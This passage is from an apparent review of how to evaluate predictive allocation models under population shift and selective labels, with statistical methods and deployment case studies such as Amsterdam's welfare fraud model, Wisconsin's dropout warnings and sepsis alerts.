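Suppose two models each misclassify 20% of people in a population that is one-fifth rural. The first has the same error rate in towns and in the countryside, while the second misclassifies 10% of townspeople and 60% of rural people. If the highest acceptable error rate is 30%, changing the rural share alone cannot make the first model fail. The second fails when the rural share reaches 40%, so its stability is 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75, or about 0.10.

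Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on American health survey data. They trained three models on data from 2015 to predict which people on low incomes had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They then calculated how much the distribution of ten important features, such as employment and health status, would have to change for the error rate to reach 44%:

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability |
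|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

The gradient-boosted trees had the lowest error, but their performance fell sharply on data from later years, while the other two models held up well. The trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a lot over time.

The stability measure correctly identified the weakest model, but its values were less informative. The random forest's value was much closer to the failing model's than to logistic regression's, yet the forest did about as well as logistic regression in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

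The formula can also use losses other than prediction error. In another experiment, Namkoong and colleagues used the loss from delays to compare ways of scheduling three types of job on one server. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had an average loss about 2% lower than a simple rule's, but its stability was lower. The simple rule held up better when the researchers simulated changes in how quickly jobs arrived and how long they took. A hospital could use each day's decision loss to calculate how much more common bad days would have to become before the average loss was unacceptable.

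*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) applies the same idea to treatment effects. If a programme raises a health score by two points for 70% of people and lowers it by three points for the rest, the average gain is half a point. That gain disappears if the share who benefit falls to 60%. Spini calculates the smallest population shift that would overturn the results of a health insurance experiment in Oregon, whose participants were older, less healthy and more often White than the average American. Of the outcomes he considered, the increase in outpatient visits was the hardest to overturn.

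### Plausible shifts and new kinds of people

A search for the worst shift may find one that will never happen. In an example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), doctors decide whom to test for a disease. Even with a moderate limit on the size of the shift, the worst case was a hospital where doctors tested every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper proposes describing possible shifts with a few adjustable quantities, such as how often doctors order a test, and asking experts which values are realistic.

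The decision-focused search has the same weakness. Using the right loss ensures that the shift it finds would damage the allocation, but that shift may be unlikely to happen. If a hospital already has records from the population it will serve, it can estimate performance there directly and doesn't need a worst case.

The limit on the size of the shift is also hard to choose. Ren and colleagues set theirs by hand, at 40 for people within a group and 6.25 for the groups. They wanted to allow meaningful shifts while still constraining them, but a hospital manager would have no obvious way to judge either number. Two shifts of the same size can also be very different. Raising the share of respiratory patients from 10% to 40% gives a chi-squared divergence of 1, and so does removing half of all patients and doubling the weight of the rest.

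*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proposes a method for learning such a limit from data, because the standard formula can be far too cautious when there are many features. That formula allows for the chance that a sample misrepresents its population. A hospital also needs to know how different its patients will be next winter, and past records can help with that only if they include similar changes.

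With the stability measure, nobody has to choose a limit in advance, but somebody still has to judge whether a stability of 0.10 is low. One way is to compare it with past changes, much as Spini compares his measure with differences between populations. The increase in respiratory patients from 10% to 40% has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.31, so a hospital that sees this every winter should regard 0.10 as low. However, a shift larger than 0.10 does no harm if it involves patients whom the model ranks well.

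Finally, reweighting past records cannot represent kinds of people who are missing from them. If a hospital has never treated children, no set of weights on its records can describe a ward full of children. This limit applies to the searches of Ren and colleagues and to the measures of Spini and of Namkoong and colleagues.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tests models by changing both people's features and the weight each person has in the data. Each kind of change carries a penalty, and a model's stability is the smallest total penalty at which its loss reaches a chosen level. In comparisons of training methods on census, insurance and COVID-19 data, a method designed to cope with altered features was the most stable when the penalty for changing features was low. A method designed to reduce the largest losses was the most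 stable when the penalty for changing weights was low. A model that passes a reweighting test may therefore still fail on people unlike those in the data.

Blanchet and colleagues measured prediction loss, not the quality of an allocation. Their method also keeps a person's outcome the same when the features change, so an adult's record with the age changed to six would keep the adult's outcome, which may be quite wrong for a child. A hospital that expects its first child patients still needs data or medical knowledge about children.

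## Whether deployment utility can be estimated in advance

A hospital considering a model usually has the features of the patients the model would rank, but their outcomes may take a year to arrive. According to *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), data without outcomes cannot reveal a model's performance unless some assumption connects the new population to the old one.

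### Reweighting the validation data

The usual assumption is covariate shift. If it holds, the hospital can reuse its validation records and give more weight to the kinds of people who are more common in the new population. Call the population behind the validation data the source, and the population where the model will be used the target. The weight of a record with features x is

w(x) = (share of the target with features x) ÷ (share of the source with features x).

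Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of urban patients and 30% of rural ones. The 1,000 validation records are 80% urban, so the error rate is 14%. The target is only 40% urban:

| | Records | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 800 | 80 | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 | 40 |
| Rural | 200 | 60 | 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 | 180 |

The weighted errors add up to 220 per 1,000, so the hospital should expect an error rate of 22%. The estimate is noisier than an ordinary one because it relies heavily on 200 records. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 500, half the number of records.

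With dozens of features, there are too many combinations to count the people who share each one, so researchers train a second model to distinguish source records from target records and calculate the weights from its predicted probabilities. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) combines such weights with a model of the expected loss. Neither method helps if outcomes have changed among people with the same features. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that methods for estimating performance without new outcomes commonly assume that only the features have shifted.

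### When the old outcomes are incomplete too

Reweighting also requires outcomes for everyone in the validation data. With selective labels, the hospital has them only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, address both problems at once. In their setting, the source has features for everybody and outcomes for some, while the target has features only. They make four assumptions:

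- Among source patients with the same features, those with a recorded outcome are no more or less likely to be ill than the rest.
- Patients with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in the source and the target.
- Every kind of source patient has some minimum chance of having a recorded outcome.
- No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source.

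Let L be the model's loss on a patient, D = 1 if the patient's outcome is on record and 0 otherwise, and π(x) the chance of a recorded outcome for source patients with features x. Ulichney and Coston prove that

average loss in the target = average over the source of w(x) × D/π(x) × L.

The first weight corrects for the change of population and the second for the missing outcomes. Suppose that doctors in the earlier example tested 400 of the 800 urban patients and only 20 of the 200 rural ones, and that the model misclassified 40 and 6 of them. The estimated error rate depends on which corrections the hospital makes:

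| Correction | Weight per urban patient | Weight per rural patient | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 11% |
| Missing outcomes | 2 | 10 | 14% |
| Change of population | 0.5 | 3 | 15% |
| Both | 1 | 30 | 22% |

Only the estimate in the last row is correct, but it depends on very few patients. If the model had misclassified seven of the tested rural patients instead of six, the estimate would be 25%.

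To reduce this noise, Ulichney and Coston use a doubly robust estimator, like those that other researchers apply to trials. It starts with a model that predicts the loss from a patient's features, averages its predictions over the target, and then corrects them using the tested source patients:

estimate = average predicted loss in the target + (1/n) × sum of w(x)/π(x) × (actual loss − predicted loss),

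where n is the number of source patients and the sum covers those with recorded outcomes. Suppose the loss model predicts an error rate of 10% for urban patients, which is right, and 20% for rural ones, which is too low. Its average over the target is 16%. Among the 20 tested rural patients it predicts four errors, but there were six, so the correction is 2 × 30/1,000, or six percentage points, and the estimate is again 22%. If the loss model had been right for both groups, the correction would have averaged zero even with the wrong weights. The remaining bias depends on the errors in the loss model multiplied by the errors in the weights, so it is small when both are small. The hospital has to fit these models on different records from the ones it uses for the estimate.

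### The test on intensive care records

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. The source hospital's patients were about average in age and ethnicity. One target hospital had younger patients and more Black patients, another had more White patients, and the third had older patients and more whose ethnicity was unknown or "other".

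In the first experiment, the patients' 26 features were real but the outcomes were simulated, so the researchers knew the true error. They trained a model on 1,095 source patients and used another 730 for the estimates, with about 30% of outcomes visible. They calculated the true error on 1,049 to 2,120 patients from each target hospital. Older patients were more likely to have the simulated outcome but less likely to have it recorded.

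The doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the model's error at all three, and its bias grew as the recording of outcomes depended more on age. One that corrected only for missing outcomes was about right at a hospital similar to the source but biased at the others. The doubly robust estimator's advantage was less clear for total estimation error, which includes noise. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at the hospital with younger patients, and correcting only for missing outcomes did about as well at the one with more White patients. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

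The comparison has two weaknesses. First, real doctors may be far more selective than even the most extreme setting, where the paper's formula gives patients in their 80s about a 25% chance of a recorded outcome, compared with just over 30% for those under 80. Second, the covariate-shift method's correction added up the errors of patients with recorded outcomes without allowing for the 70% whose outcomes were missing, so it would be too small even if recording were random.

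The second experiment used real results from four laboratory tests, including two for signs of heart trouble and one for low blood oxygen. Doctors had ordered each test for only some patients. For BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, the model's error on tested source patients was well below the doubly robust estimate of its error at two of the target hospitals. For other tests and hospitals, the methods roughly agreed. The results of unordered tests are unknown, so the experiment shows that the choice of method matters but not which estimate was closest to the true error.

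### What the records cannot show

Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that their first two assumptions cannot be tested directly. In the example, doctors left 180 rural patients untested, and the calculation assumes that the model misclassifies 30% of them, the same rate as among tested rural patients. If it actually misclassifies half, the error rate in the target population is about 33%, not 22%. The hospital's records would be the same in either case, so they cannot show which rate is correct.

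The first assumption is doubtful whenever doctors know things that the features don't record. In the study by Schubert and colleagues, doctors probably tested patients with harmless-looking electrocardiograms because of other worries, and reweighting by the electrocardiogram alone would not have corrected for those. Ulichney and Coston's model of the laboratory tests used demographics, admission details and type of unit, but a doctor deciding on a heart test also sees the patient's symptoms.

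A hospital can partly check the third assumption by looking for kinds of patients who almost never have a recorded outcome. It can also compare patient features in the source and target populations to see whether the target includes kinds of patients who are rare or absent in the source.

In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston violated the assumptions one at a time. When a hidden factor affected both the outcome and whether that outcome was recorded, all the methods became more biased as the factor's influence grew. Bias also increased for all the methods when outcomes changed for people with the same features. The doubly robust estimator performed better for groups that had no recorded outcomes or were rare in the source.

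### From average loss to the top of the list

The estimator gives the average loss over everyone in the target. A top-k programme needs to know how many of the k selected people will be qualified, and who they are depends on the other applicants. The table shows a programme with places for 10% of people:

| Score | Chance of being qualified | Share of the source | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
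| High | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 16% |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 80% |

In validation, every place goes to someone with a high score, so precision is 80%. Reweighting the selected people would still give an estimate of 80% in the target, but only 40 people per 1,000 would be above the old cut-off, leaving 60 of the 100 places empty. If the programme lowers the cut-off to fill them, it selects 40 people with high scores and 60 with medium ones. Of these, 32 high scorers and 30 medium scorers are qualified, so precision is 62%.

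The hospital can find the new cut-off without outcome data by scoring the people in the target population and seeing where the places run out. With the cut-off fixed, each person contributes 1 to utility if they are selected and qualified, and 0 otherwise. The hospital can then average this contribution by using it in place of the loss in Ulichney and Coston's formula. But their confidence intervals assume a loss function chosen in advance, so they would omit the uncertainty about the cut-off. If the programme fills its places every day, the hospital also has to repeat the calculation for realistic sets of daily arrivals, because the cut-off depends on who arrives that day.

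Another method, MOVAL, estimates performance from the model's own confidence. It uses validation data to learn how confidence relates to correctness, then applies that relationship to new cases. But *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* advises against relying on MOVAL alone where precision is the priority, because it can calibrate precision only on the cases the model flags.

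Recent research mostly studies capacity limits and population changes separately. *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (2025) starts with a rule that treats everyone expected to benefit, then raises the cut-off until the treated share fits capacity. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) uses doubly robust scores to evaluate fixed-budget policies on held-out people. *Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints* (2025) treats the age and sex distribution in its sample as that of the target population.

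Work on changing populations has mostly studied policies in general rather than policies that allocate a fixed number of places. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020) derived a doubly robust estimate of a policy's value in a shifted population and the best accuracy any such estimate can achieve. *Optimal Policy Adaptation under Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a similar estimate to choose a policy for the new population. Most theoretical guarantees for learned policies assume no shift at all, according to *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which instead seeks the policy that performs best under the worst permitted shift.

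*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) found that the value of a top-k rule can be hard to estimate from past allocations, even without a shift. As in the trial-based estimates, a past record counts only if it matches the new rule's choice, and its weight is 1 divided by the probability that the earlier policy made that choice. If the earlier policy gave similar patients a place 2% of the time, each record of a patient who got a place represents 50 people.

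Li compared estimators on five datasets and counted an estimate as a failure if it was typically off by more than 10%. When the earlier policy was nearly deterministic, simple weighting failed in 8% of cases if that policy used the same scores as the new rule, and in 32% if its scores were unrelated. When Li estimated the earlier policy's probabilities instead of using the true ones, simple weighting's failure rate across all settings rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, while doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Li simulated the earlier policies and describes them as a hard case because their probabilities were difficult to estimate.

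Using separate data to develop and evaluate a rule reduced the upward bias in its estimated value by 58% to 92%. An organisation whose population has also changed would have to multiply the weights used to evaluate the rule by weights for that shift, which would usually leave even fewer useful records.

If utility means benefit instead of need, the organisation also needs treatment effects from a trial, reweighted to its own population. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) warns that a few extreme weights can dominate the result, and that a change in standard care can make an effect model rank patients wrongly even if they are similar to those in the trial. If the model can't be retrained, the paper recommends using it only for kinds of patients with strong trial evidence.

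### Splitting a drop in performance

Once the target's first outcomes arrive, the organisation can check its estimate. If performance has fallen, it can also ask why. Let R₀(x) be the average loss for people with features x in the source and R₁(x) the same for the target. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the change in loss into two parts:

change = (E₁[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + E₁[R₁ − R₀],

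where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the people in the source and the target. The first part comes from covariate shift and the second from conditional shift. Suppose the model in the urban and rural example turns out to misclassify 15% of urban patients and 35% of rural ones in the target, or 27% overall. The error rate has risen by 13 points since validation. Eight of these come from the larger share of rural patients, which reweighting predicted, and five from changed outcomes, which it could not predict.

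The formula fails if the target includes people unlike anyone in the source, because R₀ is then unknown for them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare outcomes only for the kinds of people common to both populations. They define a shared population in which the share of people with features x is proportional to

p(x)q(x) ÷ (p(x) + q(x)),

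where p(x) and q(x) are the shares in the source and the target. In the example, the shared population is 64% urban and 36% rural. The drop now has three parts: going from the source to the shared population adds 3.2 points of error, the changed outcomes add 5, and going from the shared population to the target adds 4.8. To estimate the parts, the researchers train a model to tell the two populations apart and give the most weight to people it cannot place with confidence.

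They tested this on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each part cost:

| Source and target | Source to shared | Changed outcomes | Shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

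Each result suggests a different remedy. In the first case, the researchers had left out education, which differs between the states and affects employment. Putting it back raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In the second, training a new model on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third, the data already included some older people, so giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers had created these problems themselves, so the experiments show that the method can recover a known cause but don't measure how often it would find an unknown one.

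The method can also show why a remedy failed. One algorithm for satellite images is designed to learn features that look the same in the source and target populations. It reduced the accuracy lost to covariate shift from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the accuracy lost to changed outcomes rose from about zero to 5.3. The total loss barely fell, because images with the same learned features now had different labels in the two populations.

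Cai and colleagues limit their method to losses that are averages over individuals, so it does not apply directly to a top-k rule. An organisation could adapt it by treating the cut-off as a separate step. In the example with three score bands, the programme reaches 80 qualified people per 1,000 in validation. After the population changes, it reaches only 32 with the old cut-off, and lowering the cut-off to fill the empty places raises this to 62.

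### Testing whether a decision is still good enough

Knowing why performance fell does not tell an organisation whether another decision would now do better. Zheng and colleagues designed their test of the optimality gap, which they call RADAR, to answer that question. It has three steps:

1. Infer the planner's priorities. The planner knows what kinds of costs matter, but the test may not know how much weight each one received. It finds the weights under which the existing decision comes closest to being optimal on the old data.
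2. Use half of the new data to find the best decision under those weights.
3. Use the other half to compare the costs of the existing decision and the new one, so that the new decision is not judged on the cases used to choose it.

The test raises an alarm if the existing decision's extra cost exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than chance would plausibly explain. Suppose the extra cost averages 0.5 per case over 400 cases, with a standard deviation of 3, and the tolerance is 0.2. The test statistic is √400 × (0.5 − 0.2)/3 = 2. This is above 1.64, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the planner should reconsider the decision.

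The alternative found in the second step may be worse than the true optimum. That makes the test more likely to miss a problem but does not cause false alarms.

For regular monitoring, Zheng and colleagues repeat the test on the most recent cases and raise the threshold to allow for the number of checks. A period that includes both old and new conditions causes no special difficulty, because a decision that is within the tolerance for each population is also within it for any mixture of them. This holds because a single decision for the mixture cannot do better than the best decision for each population.

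The guarantees require the existing decision to have been optimal under the old conditions and the planner's costs to have the assumed form. Even then, several sets of weights may explain the same decision, and in one example 40.6% of all possible weights did. After a small harmful shift, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.088 depending on the weights, so it could be within or well above the tolerance of 0.005. More data would not have resolved this, because the uncertainty was about what the planner wanted. After a larger shift, the gap was at least 0.084 under all of these weights, so the planner should have changed the decision whatever the priorities. An organisation that states its priorities can skip the first step, inferring weights from the existing decision, and avoid this problem.

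The test also needs enough data to detect a gap. In the shelf-space experiment, it detected a medium-sized harmful shift in only 38% of trials and a small one in 14%.

In Atlanta, a separate study found that workload variation between police zones rose by 18% in 2017, the year after the alarm, and that the new zones of 2019 also shortened response times to urgent calls by 5.8%. These findings fit the alarm, but this is one case, and the researchers had to choose the tolerance.

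The Atlanta planners could measure workload and response times soon after each incident. In a care programme, the harm from a poor allocation depends on who later becomes ill, so a hospital would have to wait for those outcomes before running the test. It could run the test sooner with predicted outcomes, but the result would then depend on the same untestable assumptions as reweighting.

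## What deployments and field trials have shown

Once a model is in use, an organisation can compare its results with its performance in validation, but few such comparisons exist. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare are still comparatively rare. The published cases may not be typical, since journalists and researchers have most reason to examine systems they suspect of failing.

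### A welfare model in Amsterdam

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities. If it looks suspicious, investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations.

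The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged every application with a score above 0.56.

Amsterdam first tried its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* later analysed the results, using tests that the city ran for the journalists on its confidential data. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

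How biased the model looked depended on the measure. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports give these figures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

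Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the four measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the other. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating. With rates this different, no realistic model can make all four measures equal across the two groups. The city chose to equalise the third because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

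The developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. Wrong flags then became about equally common in the two groups, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city's internal validation tests now showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also stated that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, so the city could use its capacity better.

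In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. An employee checked each flag before a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations went up instead of down, and the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation was about the same as under the caseworkers' process. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

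The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to a summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The drop in false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account, because if a model flags more applications and the same share of those flagged deserve investigation, the number of false positives must rise. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications.

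The excess of flags has a likely explanation in selective labels. The training data covered only people whom the city had already investigated, and more than half of them had the label "investigation worthy". Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of all applications were really worth investigating, and that the two sets differed in no other way. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to odds of

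(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096,

or a chance of about 9%. To flag only applications that were more likely than not to deserve investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of 0.93.

This correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The city could therefore have avoided the problem by flagging only as many of the highest-scoring applications as its investigators could handle (a top-k rule). Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher threshold would easily have reduced the number of flags. A shorter list would probably also have contained a larger share of applications worth investigating, so the pilot may make the model's ranking look worse than it was.

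The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The new weights may have overcorrected on new applicants, but chance could also have contributed. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied and the pilot produced 100 wrong flags. A 22% difference would mean 55 for women and 45 for men, and a gap at least that large would occur more than a third of the time even without bias. With 400 wrong flags, a difference of 22% or more would occur about 5% of the time. The pilot may have been too short to show whether the model was fair, which would fit the city's description of the analysis as inconclusive.

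After the pilot ended, the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Some critics objected to the project regardless of its test results. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had called for an end to it in March 2022, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A member of the city council asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

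### Early warnings in schools

The predictions of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System remained accurate in use, but it is unclear whether they helped anyone. Since 2012, the system has used more than 40 features to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. Schools have limited extra help to give, and counsellors mainly use the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) studied the system using data on more than 200,000 students. Of those labelled low-risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk and about 90% of students statewide.

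The researchers used a *regression discontinuity design* to test whether the label made a difference. The system divides a continuous score into risk categories, so students just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical but get different labels. Any sudden jump in graduation at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the label. They estimated that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 12%.

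The result is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit. Detecting a true effect of 5% four times out of five would require an interval half as wide, and therefore roughly four times as many students near the cut-off, although this study already had about ten times as much data as earlier ones. The estimate applies only to students near a cut-off, and the effect could be different for those at the highest risk.

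Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. If so, the gap between validation performance and real-world utility comes from what staff do with the score. About two thirds of schools logged on regularly, but the effect remained uncertain even among schools that actively used the system.

Earlier randomised trials also had disappointing results. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. The schools also found it hard to put into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

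Individual predictions may also have added little to what the state already knew. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin, and within a school, test scores and other individual features were only weakly related to graduation. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by school and district characteristics would raise graduation rates at least as much as choosing them by individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be much more actionable for the state.

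The argument assumes, as Shirali and colleagues' comparison of individual and group targeting does, that help works equally well for everyone who needs it. Here, that means every student who is not already very likely to graduate. If help worked best for a particular kind of student within each school, individual predictions could be worth more. The researchers also warn against applying their conclusion to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

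Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising protocol raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The protocol included advice as well as data, so the result doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. A trial could separate the effect of the predictions from that of the advice by adding a third group, in which randomly chosen students received the same amount of advice.

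### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Some hospitals use models to flag patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The scarce resource is the time of doctors and nurses, who cannot examine every patient closely. In a 2021 external validation by Wong and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

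The alerts covered 33% of the sepsis cases, only about 1.8 times the share expected from flagging the same number of patients at random. Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to ignore correct ones. The validation tested only predictions, so these figures don't show whether the model helped or harmed patients. They also don't show whether the weak performance came from differences in the patients, in how sepsis was recorded, or in something else.

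Other sepsis models have done better than Epic's, which suggests that its poor performance was not inherent to predicting sepsis. One model increased the treatment patients received, and a later test showed that it also worked at another location. Mortality fell after a hospital introduced another model, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in staffing or in the patients admitted.

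### What staff do with a score

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how judges respond to a risk score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. For 30 months from 2017, the court system calculated the score for every case but randomized whether the judge saw it. Liu and colleagues report that seeing the score made judges more lenient towards women but had a negligible effect on decisions overall, and outcomes hardly differed. Bail has no fixed number of places, but the same problem can arise where places are limited, because even a perfect model adds nothing if staff would choose the same people without it.

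Staff can also respond differently to the same score. In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Under the law, they were to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a financial bond unless they gave a reason not to. Such releases became more common, but they increased more for White defendants than for Black defendants in the same risk category. In the short term, the increase was 30% larger for White defendants at low risk and 62% larger at moderate risk. Checking the scores alone would not have revealed this disparity because it arose in the judges' decisions.

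Some child welfare caseworkers have altered the information they enter into a model to get the score they want, because they had no other way to use their own judgement. An organisation that later trains a new model on those entries will be using inaccurate data.

Overriding a model can be sensible when staff have information the model lacks, but outcomes alone are a poor guide to whether an override was right. Suppose a nurse gives the last place to a patient with a 60% chance of being qualified instead of the model's choice, who has a 50% chance. The nurse has made the better choice, but if the two outcomes are independent, there is a 20% chance that the nurse's patient will turn out to be unqualified and the model's patient qualified, which would make the override look like a mistake.

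Liu and colleagues describe a fairer comparison, which measures staff against an ideal decision-maker who sees both the human judgement and the model's prediction and knows how reliable each has been. For this, an organisation must record what staff think about a representative set of cases before they see the score. Researchers can also test whether these judgements help predict outcomes after accounting for the model's features. If they do, staff have useful information that the model lacks.

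### Why trials of allocations can mislead

The usual assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else fails when people compete for places. Suppose 200 patients compete for ten appointments with a nurse, and each appointment has a 20% chance of preventing a hospital admission, whoever gets it. Researchers show the nurse a risk score for a random half of the patients. The nurse worries more about patients with an alarming score, so that half gets eight appointments instead of five:

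| | Appointments | Admissions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown | 8 | 1.6 |
| Score hidden | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total with the trial | 10 | 2.0 |
| Total without any scores | 10 | 2.0 |

The score has only moved appointments from one half to the other, but the trial would appear to show that it prevents 1.2 admissions per 100 patients. The Wisconsin estimate could have a similar bias. If counsellors took time from students just below a cut-off to help those above it, the difference between the two groups would be larger than the gain from the label.

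Limited capacity can also make a small trial a poor guide to a large programme. Liu and colleagues cite a digital health service that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial. The non-profit running it had few staff. They had time for everyone in the pilot, but waits grew as the service took on more patients at once.

Even when people in a trial don't compete for places, sharing a decision-maker can link their outcomes. A judge who sees scores for some defendants may start to judge the others differently, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Participants may also pay more attention to a score because they know researchers are watching, or because it appears in only some of the cases. Effects in social programmes are usually small, so a trial may need many people to detect them.

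### Designs that fit scarce places

One solution is to randomise whole organisations, as the trial with 73 schools did. Each school has its own counsellors, so a student who gets help because of a score takes it from another student at the same school, and the school's overall results include both the gain and the loss. The estimates are less precise, however, because students at the same school resemble one another. Adding more students from each school therefore improves precision less than adding more schools.

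In a *tie-breaking design*, an organisation draws lots only among people whose score is at the cut-off. Suppose a programme has 100 places. The 80 applicants with the highest scores get places, and the next 40, who all have the same score, draw lots for the remaining 20. Comparing the winners with the losers shows how much a place helps people at the margin. Researchers used this design in an early evaluation of compulsory services for unemployed people with a high predicted risk of long unemployment. The result helps in deciding whether to pay for more places, because those places would go to similar people. But it doesn't show whether the model chose recipients better than staff would have.

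When a programme follows the score strictly and has no ties, researchers can use a regression discontinuity if somebody has kept the old scores. If staff sometimes depart from the score, researchers can use a "fuzzy" version, which accounts for crossing the cut-off changing only a person's chance of a place. For example, if crossing it raises this chance from 30% to 70% and the graduation rate by two percentage points, the effect of a place is about 2/0.4, or five percentage points, for students whose place depended on the cut-off. This assumes that the label affects students only through the place.

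When a programme allocates places strictly by score, evaluators can compare similar people who did and did not get a place only near the cut-off. Further from it, people with similar scores all get the same decision, so even a large set of records cannot show what would have happened under the opposite one. Partial lotteries, which some researchers favour as fairer, would also make a programme easier to evaluate because they allow this comparison across a wider range of scores.

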